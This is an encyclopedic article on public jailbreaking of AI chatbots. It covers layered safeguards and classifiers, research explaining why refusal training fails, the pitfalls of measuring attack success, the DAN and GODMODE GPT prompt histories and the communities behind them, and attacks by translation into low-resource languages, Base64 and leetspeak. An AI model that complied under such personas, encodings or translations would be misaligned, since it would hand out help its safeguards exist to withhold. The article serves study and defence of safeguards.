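# Community jailbreaking of AI chatbots: "godmode" prompts, language switching and altered scripts

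## How chatbot safeguards work and what counts as breaking them

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI chatbot to produce something its safeguards exist to prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon. People began sharing jailbreaks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and loose online communities, many of whose members use pseudonyms, have published new ones ever since. Some of the best-known methods change the language, script or spelling of a request without changing its meaning. Jailbreakers use "godmode" to mean a state in which a chatbot appears to answer anything. Their work overlaps with red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, with or without its owner's invitation.

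People looking at the same screenshots often disagree about whether someone has broken a chatbot's safeguards. A modern chatbot has several, and a jailbreak can get past one without affecting the rest. Researchers also count successes in different ways, and an answer that breaks the rules may be useless.

### The path of a request

Before a chatbot's model processes a message, software splits the text into tokens, which can be whole common words, pieces of rarer words or single characters. The software gives each token a number, and the model receives only these numbers. Misspelling a word or writing it in another script (a writing system, such as Latin or Cyrillic) produces different tokens, so the model's input changes even where a human reader would hardly notice.

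The company or developer running the chatbot also puts a system prompt in front of the user's question. This text sets out the chatbot's role and rules, and ordinary users cannot edit it.

On some services, an input classifier then checks the request. A safety classifier is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the main model, that reads requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Running a large classifier on every message takes a lot of computing power, so the system has two stages. A classifier that needs less computing power screens everything and passes suspicious messages, about a tenth of the traffic in one version, to a more accurate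 one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

If nothing blocks the request, it goes to the main model, which has learned to decline harmful requests through refusal training. This training typically rewards the model for answers that human raters or other AI systems prefer. Refusing is a learned tendency stored in the same weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) that produce every other answer, and the model contains no list of forbidden topics.

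An output classifier checks the model's answer as it is written and can stop it midway, a feature the programmer Simon Willison highlighted when Anthropic published its first version in 2025. That version of the output classifier checked only the answer, so attackers had the model replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which checks each stretch of the answer together with the request that led to it. Red-teamers found 13 serious attacks in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is roughly half the old one, but two attacks are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

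The last layer works on a longer timescale. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to find successful and attempted jailbreaks that the real-time ones may have missed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the company released GPT-6 Astra, lists "offline detection and threat disruption" alongside model refusals and classifiers. It adds that accounts the company rates as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of requests. Anthropic lets some users work without the classifiers. Two people can therefore send the same words to the same model and get different results.

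### Getting past one layer

A role-play prompt might get the main model to write something forbidden in plain English, but the output classifier could still check that text. Sometimes a disguised request gets through the input classifier and the model declines it anyway. Even an attack that beats every real-time check leaves a record for the people who review accounts later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this arrangement "defense in depth" and says that no single mechanism in it is a perfect defence.

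Published test results often cover only one layer of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the main model with the production safeguards switched off, and notes that classifiers make the real product much harder to jailbreak. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on safeguards for Google's models, counts an attack as successful only if the monitor fails to flag it and a separate AI judge finds the model's answer harmful. Without the second condition, an attack could count as successful just because the request had been reworded until it was no longer harmful.

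Safeguard layers do not fail independently, so multiplying their miss rates can underestimate how many attacks get through. If two layers each missed one attack in ten independently, one in a hundred would get past both. But a request in an unusual code may evade both because the model's refusal training does not cover it and a small classifier cannot decode it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early warning of this problem and argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, or attackers will use whatever abilities the model has and the filter lacks.

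### Two reasons refusal training fails

The standard explanation for why jailbreaks work on the main model also comes from *Jailbroken*, which proposes two causes. To test this explanation, the authors built attacks based on each cause and tried them, along with prompts from a jailbreak-sharing site, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. In the main test, they used 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own red-teaming and labelled the answers by hand.

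The researchers call one cause of jailbreaks competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two goals conflict with the third. One such attack tells the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic opening. The attack worked on 22% of requests with GPT-4, but only 6% when the researchers changed the required opening to a plain greeting. Another attack forbids words and phrases common in refusals. It worked on 25% of requests, and on none when the researchers reversed its rules. The test used only 32 requests, so these percentages represent few cases (seven against two, and eight against zero), but the comparisons suggest that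 the attacks worked because of their specific instructions, not merely because the prompts were odd.

The other cause, mismatched generalization, explains most of the attacks that use language and script. A model first learns from a huge range of text, including many languages, codes and odd spellings, but its refusal training covers far less. It can therefore process some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as plain characters, in which "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=". GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of requests in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, because it could not follow Base64, and 91% of its replies were unclear. The paper puts translation, Morse code and leetspeak (spelling that replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols) in the same category, although leetspeak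 on its own did little in its tests, working on 9% of requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude.

Attacks that exploited both causes worked far better than those that exploited only one. The strongest combination drew harmful answers from GPT-4 for 94% of the requests and from Claude for 81%. Claude refused every role-play prompt, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but this did not protect it from other kinds of attack, at least one of which succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

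This explanation was a hypothesis about models whose training data outsiders could not inspect, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. Researchers still build on it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from mismatched generalization and tests whether techniques that a model resists one at a time can succeed when combined. Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models and more data would not solve the problem on their own, and developers have made progress by changing the training itself. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found high refusal rates on a separate set of fixed jailbreak prompts, half of which came from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training. Refusal can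 therefore extend to attacks that were not in a model's training, though not to all of them, and a failure rate of 8.5% is still large when an attacker can keep trying.

### Prompt injection and altered weights

Prompt injection, which is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, means inserting instructions into a system that is supposed to follow someone else's. OpenAI distinguishes direct injection, in which a user tries to override the system prompt or the developer's instructions, from indirect injection, in which the malicious instructions are in third-party content, such as a web page or an email, that an AI agent processes during a task. The user is the victim of an indirect injection, whereas a jailbreak is the user's own attempt to get forbidden help, regardless of whose instructions stand in the way.

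The underlying weakness can be the same, however. Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on what they call role confusion. A model receives the system prompt, the user's message and its own reasoning as one run of tokens, with markers to show which is which, but the researchers found that models rely heavily on the style of a passage to tell whose it is. A user can therefore get a model to treat text as its own private reasoning by imitating the style of that reasoning. When the researchers reworded the fake reasoning to change its style but not its meaning, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

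Jailbreaking also differs from altering a model's weights, which anyone can do if they can download the model or pay a company to train it further. yongzx's *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"* cites the well-known finding that further training, even on harmless data, can leave a model unable to refuse. A jailbreaker in the sense of *Jailbroken* has only the chat window and cannot see the weights, edit the system prompt or rewrite earlier messages.

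### Counting successes

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. A researcher takes *n* requests, allows up to *K* attempts at each, and has a judge (a person or a model) decide whether each answer counts as harmful. Then

attack success rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where sᵢ is 1 if the judge accepted at least one answer to request *i*, and 0 if it accepted none. If 20 requests out of 50 yield a harmful answer, the rate is 40%. Despite its name, the measure counts requests and not attacks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out. Forty-nine refusals followed by one harmful answer score the same as fifty harmful answers.

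The chance of breaking a safeguard depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The formula is only a rough guide, because real attempts are seldom independent and some requests may have no chance of success. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better, but one who loses the account after thirty tries will do worse, which is a good reason to monitor accounts.

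Chouldechova and colleagues found that published comparisons often ignore this. One paper reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it allowed 392 answers per request for its own method and only one for the rival. Chouldechova's team also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small version of Meta's Llama 2. They turned up the randomness of its answers and sampled 50 for each request. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier survey had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Some of the requests labelled harmful in that set were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

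The choice of judge can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into four languages with little text available for training models, including Zulu, and tried them on three small, freely downloadable models. One judge searched the answers for stock refusal phrases and counted every answer without one as a success, which gave an attack success rate of 96.0%. A second judge, an AI model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, gave 2.7%. The researchers read one model's answers themselves and found that in 31 of 50 cases it had only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. The results are weak evidence about today's large commercial models, but they show that a high reported success rate can come almost entirely from the choice of judge.

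Even a fairly accurate judge distorts the results when real successes are rare. If an attack works on 5% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but mislabels 10% of harmless ones as harmful, the measured success rate will be 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 95% = 14%, nearly three times the true rate.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks, and what the attacker gains

An attack success rate does not show whether one method unblocked many behaviours or many methods unblocked one each. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only a specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of prohibited tasks with one method. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* adds a less serious category, the minor jailbreak. Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, which causes false alarms, and a minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within that margin.

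Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a particular domain. This is narrower than "godmode" suggests, since a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons may not work on requests about hacking. The researchers asked red-teamers to find a single strategy that would get the system to answer eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. In more than 1,700 hours of work on the final version of the system, nobody found one that produced answers to all eight as detailed as an unprotected model's. Such a result depends on who does the testing. An intermediate version also survived the organised bounty programme, but experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using considerable effort and automated tools.

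A model complies when it answers instead of refusing; uplift is what the answer adds to what the attacker could already find or do. Wei and colleagues measured compliance. They counted any on-topic answer without scoring its quality, though they remarked that the answers often seemed accurate. Later work found that the disguises that get past classifiers can make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that break up the request and obscure the reply, using graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but it got 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that a better disguise could reduce accuracy less.

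Uplift also depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. In the draft severity scale for jailbreaks it published in July 2026, Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a grave flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used piece of software. That answer would have helped an attacker greatly before anyone else knew of the flaw, but it gives no help today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

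## From DAN to GODMODE GPT: how jailbreak prompts are made and shared

The first widely known jailbreak prompt appeared about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 15 December 2022, according to the meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, a Reddit user named Seabout explained how to make the chatbot play DAN, a character that could "Do Anything Now". Within two months, other users had revised the DAN prompt up to version 5.0. Many later jailbreaks, including the "GODMODE" chatbot of 2024, developed in the same way. Somebody posted a prompt, other people copied and repaired it, and the company tried to block it.

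### DAN and its versions

Reddit users numbered the versions of DAN like software releases. AfSchool posted version 2.0 a day after the original, to fix problems with it. Several users, including the one who wrote version 2.5, noticed that some words in the prompt, such as "inappropriate", made ChatGPT drop the character. Version 3.0 followed on 9 January 2023, at about the time OpenAI cracked down on jailbreaks. By 6 February, users of the forum r/ChatGPT were asking whether OpenAI had trained the model to stop responding to the name DAN, and whether they should pick another. They were guessing from the chatbot's replies, which vary from one attempt to the next, so a refusal could be due to a patch or to chance.

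On 4 February, a user posting as SessionGloomy published DAN 5.0, which turned the conversation into a game. ChatGPT started with 35 points, lost four for every refusal, and would "die" when it ran out, after nine refusals. SessionGloomy thought this scared the chatbot into obeying. The points may simply have added another instruction to stay in character to the several already in the prompt. A Twitter post about DAN 5.0 got almost 7,300 likes in a day and spread the prompt well beyond Reddit.

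Much of what DAN told people was false, because the prompts encouraged the model to make things up. In one early screenshot, DAN says the sky is purple and made of jellybeans, and SessionGloomy listed convincing people that the Earth is purple as one of version 5.0's abilities. A later version, DAN Heavy, could pose as a top-secret hacker, but Pero reported in *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building* that the "malware" it wrote was nonsense. A reply in DAN's voice showed that the model had stopped refusing, but not that the answer was useful.

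### Why a persona can work

DAN is a persona prompt, a type of jailbreak in which the user asks the model to speak as somebody else. The user typically describes a character whose main trait is ignoring rules, tells the model to stay in character, and forbids the phrases chatbots use when they refuse. Some users ask for two answers, one from the ordinary chatbot and one from the character.

Asking a model to play a rule-breaker can work because of what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. Once the model has taken on the role, refusing would disobey the user and break character, so the goals of following instructions and producing a plausible continuation of the text can both favour answering. Asking for two answers may also help, because the model can write the refusal it has learned and still follow the instruction.

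*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts' writers had added other techniques to the persona. Some claimed that the user had switched on a special developer mode. Others declared the conversation an exception to the usual ethical rules, or hid the request inside an imaginary computer in a fictional world. Prompts also grew longer, with peaks in the months when OpenAI released updated models. The average jailbreak prompt had 555 tokens, one and a half times as many as an ordinary shared prompt, though the researchers found no significant link between length and success.

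Most of the jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, so a filter for role-play in general would block many people who only wanted to play a game or write fiction. Developers can instead train the model itself against personas, as Anthropic apparently did with Claude v1.3.

### Jailbreak Chat

In early 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, built a website called Jailbreak Chat to collect jailbreak prompts. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reports that he posted prompts from Reddit and other forums along with some of his own, and that visitors could add more, try existing ones, and vote them up or down according to how well they worked. Albert also wrote a newsletter, which had several thousand followers by April.

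The votes gave newcomers somewhere to start, but they were a poor measure of how well a prompt worked. Visitors asked different questions at different times, and each judged success by their own standard. OpenAI was also changing its models. One of the site's prompts had the chatbot play an evil confidant. It got the original ChatGPT model to explain how to pick a lock, but it seemed to work only occasionally on the newly released GPT-4.

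An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, though it would warn, suspend or ban users who kept sending prompts that broke its policies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models. He added that OpenAI was considering a bounty programme that would pay people for finding weaknesses.

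Jailbreak Chat was active only briefly. Shen and colleagues found 79 prompts there and noted that the site stopped updating after May 2023.

### Who posted jailbreaks, and how they spread

Shen and colleagues searched much more widely, gathering 15,140 prompts of all kinds from three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat service Discord, three prompt-sharing websites (one of them Jailbreak Chat) and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these, about 9%, as jailbreaks, relying mostly on the labels users had given their own posts. To check the labels, three people independently reviewed 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 ordinary ones, and they agreed almost perfectly on which were which.

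The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which posted only one. A small group did much of the upkeep, with 28 accounts posting jailbreaks over more than 100 days and averaging nine prompts each. The busiest, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models. These figures count accounts rather than people, so someone active on both Reddit and Discord would probably be counted twice.

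The 131 "jailbreak communities" in the paper are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. The researchers calculated how many single-character edits would turn each prompt into every other, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities. About 91% of the communities contained fewer than nine prompts. These small communities came from two accounts on average and circulated for 42 days, while the 11 largest came from an average of 24 accounts and circulated for 208 days. The researchers suggest that people copy and adapt the prompts that work and abandon the rest. That seems likely, although a prompt could also spread because it was funny or because somebody famous shared it.

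The basic DAN family was the earliest of the large families. Its first prompt in this collection dates from 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after Seabout's post. The gap is probably due to sampling, because DAN began on r/ChatGPT and the collection has no prompts from that subreddit before February 2023.

New prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites about 23 days later. But in the autumn of 2023, websites such as FlowGPT began to supply more than three-quarters of each month's jailbreaks. The researchers found users of one family of Discord prompts asking each other not to repost them in public, to avoid detection. Those prompts took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

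### How well the prompts worked in 2023

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 largest families: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions on each of 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. The researchers asked each question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 trials (13 topics × 30 questions × 55 prompts × 5 repeats). An answer counted as a success only if it answered the question, so explaining in general terms what a botnet is did not count as explaining how to build one. The rates below are shares of all answers, a stricter measure than the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

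On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the 55 prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, and the best one succeeded 99.8% of the time. GPT-4 was no more resistant, with the same average and a best result of 99.9%. But GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions without a jailbreak, because the restricted topics included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which it seldom refused to discuss. The effect of the jailbreaks is clearer for questions about illegal activity, of which GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% without a jailbreak, 51.7% with an average one and all with the best.

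Jailbreaks could even make a model answer fewer questions. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the questions about lobbying without a jailbreak but only 89.6% with one. In one case, a model playing an erotic persona declined to write campaign emails because the task was outside that persona's role.

These figures are all for models that OpenAI has long since replaced. The researchers got a more lasting result by repeating the test on three successive versions of GPT-3.5. They also tried 129 prompts from the smaller families.

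| Share of questions answered | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| 55 widely shared prompts, average | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Best of the 55 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| 129 less widely shared prompts, average | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| Best of the 129 | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |

Between June and November, a change affected the jailbreak prompts but not plain questions. When the researchers put a harmless sum, 1 + 1, inside prompts that no longer worked, the November model refused to answer that too. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreak itself, whatever question it contained.

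The safeguard was easy to weaken by rewording the prompts. Misspelling a tenth of the words in the best prompts raised the top success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%, and translating the prompts into Chinese and back raised it to 60.0%. The average success rate recovered less, reaching 38.8% with the most effective kind of rewording, compared with 67.1% in June. It usually took fewer than ten rewrites to do better than the original wording.

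### Did companies patch public prompts quickly?

Some Discord users kept their jailbreak prompts private, evidently because they expected a published prompt to stop working almost at once, since the company could see it too.

The survival figures in *Do Anything Now* don't necessarily contradict this, because they measure how long people kept posting a prompt or left it online. The basic DAN family circulated for 276 days, and the earliest of the five strongest prompts stayed online for more than 240 days, but a prompt can remain on a website for months after it stops working.

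The tests on successive models are better evidence, and they show that patching was slow. Widely shared prompts worked about as well on the June version as on the March one. On these figures, a typical DAN prompt from January 2023 would still have worked on a model released five months later. By November, 39 of the 55 prompts had fallen below a 10% success rate, but the patching was incomplete, because small changes in wording made some prompts work again.

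The researchers tested fixed versions of the model that OpenAI offered to developers. The ChatGPT website may have changed sooner, which would fit the complaints about DAN on Reddit in January and February. The collection also includes prompts that people wrote later in 2023, so the tests on the March and June versions partly measure how newer prompts did against older models.

Keeping a prompt obscure may have helped a little. The less widely shared prompts did better on the November model, and three of them, two from Discord, still succeeded more than 80% of the time. But there were 129 less widely shared prompts and 55 widely shared ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain an exceptional prompt.

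### Why people write jailbreaks

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, as DAN was spreading. They started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. Several participants worked at universities or at companies such as Microsoft and Google, and others included an artist, a game designer and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm.

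Most participants did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. They typically spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. One described a trance of trial and error that could last an hour or two without their planning it. Attention was also a reward. One participant's post of a rap song rewritten in the style of the *Canterbury Tales* reached about 100,000 people. Some hoped to be hired, and some already did this work for a living.

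Many participants also had a serious purpose. One wanted the public to understand that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have AI under control, and that a clever opponent could break it immediately. Another worried about the products companies were building on these models, and described a website for generating children's stories that an attacker had used to produce pictures of beheadings. Participants disagreed about which failures mattered, and a few cared little whether a chatbot could say something offensive and worried more about automated hacking or misinformation.

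The interviewees constantly learned from each other. One estimated that the core of the scene was at most a dozen people on Twitter, passing ideas around like improvisational actors. A member of one company's red team said the team had started with methods from academic research, then gone back to "what literally every Twitter user has been doing". Few participants kept proper records, and most of what the community knew was in screenshots.

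Inie and colleagues define this activity as non-malicious, which is the weakest part of their account. They chose people who shared their work openly, and acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview. Their findings describe hobbyists and researchers who posted in public, and do not show how many others used the same prompts to do harm. Pero cites the security company Check Point, which found would-be criminals using a fairly simple script to get round OpenAI's moderation and produce phishing messages and malware.

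Writing a jailbreak did not take much expertise. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), Yu and colleagues asked 92 people from varied backgrounds to try it. People with no training in computing or language models could do it, although those who said they knew more about jailbreaking tended to succeed more often.

Some jailbreakers saw jailbreaking as a protest. SessionGloomy told Pero that it was a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship by OpenAI", and Vice described a community that saw itself as fighting the company's growing secrecy about its models. Altman was somewhat sympathetic. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had worked on jailbreaking an iPhone as a child, and that people jailbroke ChatGPT because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to give them enough control over it. More permissive chatbots may therefore reduce jailbreaking by people who wanted ChatGPT to swear or write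 a violent story, but they would not satisfy those who enjoy beating a safeguard for its own sake.

### GODMODE GPT

The best-known jailbreaker of the following years is Pliny the Prompter, later Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous person who posts jailbreaks of new models, often within hours of their release. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on the morning of 13 May 2024, and Pliny published a prompt for it about four hours later (VentureBeat, 2024). The prompt set a fixed format for the reply and asked for part of it in leetspeak.

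On 29 May Pliny released GODMODE GPT. OpenAI lets users create and share custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with the creator's own instructions built in. Pliny put a jailbreak into those instructions, so anybody who opened GODMODE GPT on OpenAI's website could ask a question without having to find, copy or repair a prompt. DAN had spread as text that each user had to paste in.

Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024) describes screenshots in which the chatbot appears to give instructions for making drugs and napalm. BGR reports that Futurism journalists tried it while it was still up and got help with making an illegal drug and hot-wiring a car. BGR also points out that people could probably find this kind of information online anyway, though more slowly. These reports are good evidence that GPT-4o stopped refusing, but they do not compare its answers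 with the results of an ordinary web search, so they don't show how much the jailbreak helped beyond that.

Both the user's requests and the chatbot's replies in the screenshots used leetspeak. Altered spelling can sometimes get a request past a filter, but Tom's Hardware could not establish whether it helped here. OpenAI did not answer Futurism's question about it, and Pliny may simply have liked how it looked.

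OpenAI removed GODMODE GPT within hours and told Futurism that it had acted because the GPT violated its policies. This was far quicker than the patching of 2023, but OpenAI only had to delete one item from its own site, not change the model. The deletion alone did not fix the weakness in GPT-4o, and anyone with a copy of the instructions could have tried them elsewhere.

It is less clear whether OpenAI also fixed the weakness. VentureBeat wrote that the company had patched the prompt of 13 May. In the same article Pliny said that, as far as they knew, none of their jailbreaks had "ever been fully patched", and that a few retries or a couple of changed words were enough to revive one. Both could be true, since Shen and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 could resist an exact prompt but still give in to a close variant. Pliny gave no numbers, though, and a jailbreak that needs several retries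 has lost some of its power.

### Pliny's aims and the BASI server

Pliny took the name from Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist who died after sailing towards the eruption of Vesuvius. In the interview, Pliny said they had started jailbreaking about nine months earlier, with no previous experience, and now did contract work that included some red-teaming. AI companies had contacted Pliny and were "quite impressed". None had banned Pliny, despite plenty of warnings.

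Pliny said they jailbreak AI partly for personal reasons. They hate being told that they cannot do something, and each new jailbreak feels like a victory over a company's researchers and resources. Pliny also hopes to persuade people that guardrails are largely futile, and that removing an AI's "chains" would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. Yet when VentureBeat asked about the dangers, Pliny replied that red-teaming is the best chance of finding harmful weaknesses and patching them. These aims are hard to reconcile, because someone who thinks guardrails are futile and wants them removed has little reason to help repair them. The same published prompt can help a company strengthen its safeguards or help other readers bypass them.

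Pliny said the hardest systems to beat were voice-only models and services with a strict filter that wipes the whole conversation, such as Microsoft's Copilot, while GPT-4o was among the easiest. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that in 2024 a separate filter was harder for an experienced attacker to beat than refusal training.

Pliny also founded BASI, a Discord server where jailbreakers work together. It began with a handful of Twitter friends who challenged each other to extract the hidden instructions from custom GPTs. VentureBeat dates the server to May 2023, which conflicts with Pliny's statement in May 2024 that they had been jailbreaking for only nine months. The podcast Latent Space later interviewed Pliny and a collaborator, John V, about the server, a smaller group called BT6, and Libertas, Pliny's public collection of jailbreak prompts. The episode notes, titled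 *Jailbreaking AGI*, list 28 members for BT6 and 40,000 for the server. The server figure presumably counts everyone who has joined, and Shen and colleagues' data suggest that only a small fraction of them would be writing new prompts.

According to the same notes, BT6 turns down work if it cannot publish the data. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, found secrecy on some Discord servers in 2023. The notes also include the claim that a text divider from Pliny's prompts has become so embedded in AI models that it now turns up by itself in WhatsApp messages. If that is right, published prompts end up in later models' training data.

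### After Reddit closed its jailbreak forum

DAN began on Reddit, which for several years had a forum devoted to jailbreaks, r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Shen and colleagues counted about 13,500 accounts on the forum in 2023. The technology site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that it had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025. Users said they had no warning. The notice on the page cited Rule 8, which forbids interfering with the normal use of Reddit, but did not explain how the forum had broken it. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* treats the ban as Reddit enforcing its own policy, not as a response to a legal demand.

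At about the same time, Pliny noticed that X, formerly Twitter, was changing its terms of service. From 15 January 2026 the terms forbade jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to override safety controls, and X could close violators' accounts. PiunikaWeb saw signs of a coordinated effort by the large platforms, but its evidence is mainly that the two events happened close together. The jailbreaking clause was also a small part of X's update, which drew attention mostly because of a dispute over the Twitter trademark.

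The bans pushed people to other platforms more than they stopped them. Members of the Reddit forum went to Discord servers, and some took their prompts to decentralised platforms that no single company can close. Pliny also continued, and in 2026 claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Closing r/ChatGPTJailbreak may also have made new jailbreaks harder for defenders to track. The forum was public, so Shen and colleagues could study it and AI companies' staff could read it. Discord servers are harder to search, and at least one group there was already hiding its prompts in 2023. But by the end of that year, websites had overtaken Reddit and Discord as the main source of new jailbreaks, so closing the forum probably cut off far fewer prompts than one would expect from its membership.

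## The 2023 experiments that got past GPT-4 by translation

On 3 March 2023, Jim Fan, an AI researcher who posts on Twitter as DrJimFan, described a way to revive a jailbreak that had stopped working. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, had become much stricter and now ignored a prompt that asked for two answers to every question, one from Bing and one from a character without rules. Fan translated these instructions into Mandarin and left the question in English. The character then answered almost every time. Spanish and French worked too, but Japanese consistently failed.

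Fan's evidence was thin, since it came from a handful of attempts at one harmless question, which asked the chatbot why it enjoyed stealing. Fan warned that the trick could stop working at any time and suggested translating everything into English before checking it as a simple fix. The explanation given in the thread was that a model may learn to behave well mainly in English if people rate its answers only in English during training. Wei and colleagues later called this kind of failure mismatched generalization.

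Models have plenty of text to learn from in Mandarin, Spanish and French, so a shortage of training text probably doesn't explain Fan's result. Microsoft may have taught Bing Chat to recognise well-known jailbreaks only in their English wording. Later that year, researchers tried translating harmful requests without adding a jailbreak prompt. They often used low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models.

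### 520 requests in 12 languages

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) put each of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a widely used test set, into 12 languages with Google Translate. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and used Google Translate again to turn its answers into English. An attacker could do the same without knowing any of the languages, for two US cents per 1,000 characters.

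The researchers classed Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani as low-resource languages; Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai and Hebrew as mid-resource; and Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi as high-resource. Human judges read the translated answers and counted an answer as harmful if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or proposed at least one step towards it. They labelled nonsense, misunderstandings and answers with no usable advice "unclear". If GPT-4 replied that it did not understand the language, that counted as a refusal.

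The table shows the results for English, for all four low-resource languages, and for the most vulnerable language in each of the other groups.

| Language of the request | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% |
| Hindi (high-resource) | 6.54% | 91.92% | 1.54% |
| Bengali (mid-resource) | 13.27% | 80.77% | 5.96% |
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |
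| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |

### Where the 79% comes from

The paper is best known for a success rate of 79%, which no single language reached. Yong and colleagues considered an attacker who tries all four low-resource languages and keeps whichever answer works, so they counted an attack as successful if at least one language produced a harmful answer. This happened for 411 of the 520 requests (79.04%), compared with 276 for Zulu alone.

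If GPT-4's failures in the four languages had been independent of each other, the combined rate would have been

1 − (0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840) = 0.84

where each number in the brackets is the share of requests that did not work in one language. The real figure is only slightly lower. Requests that failed in one language therefore often worked in another, and it paid the attacker to keep switching.

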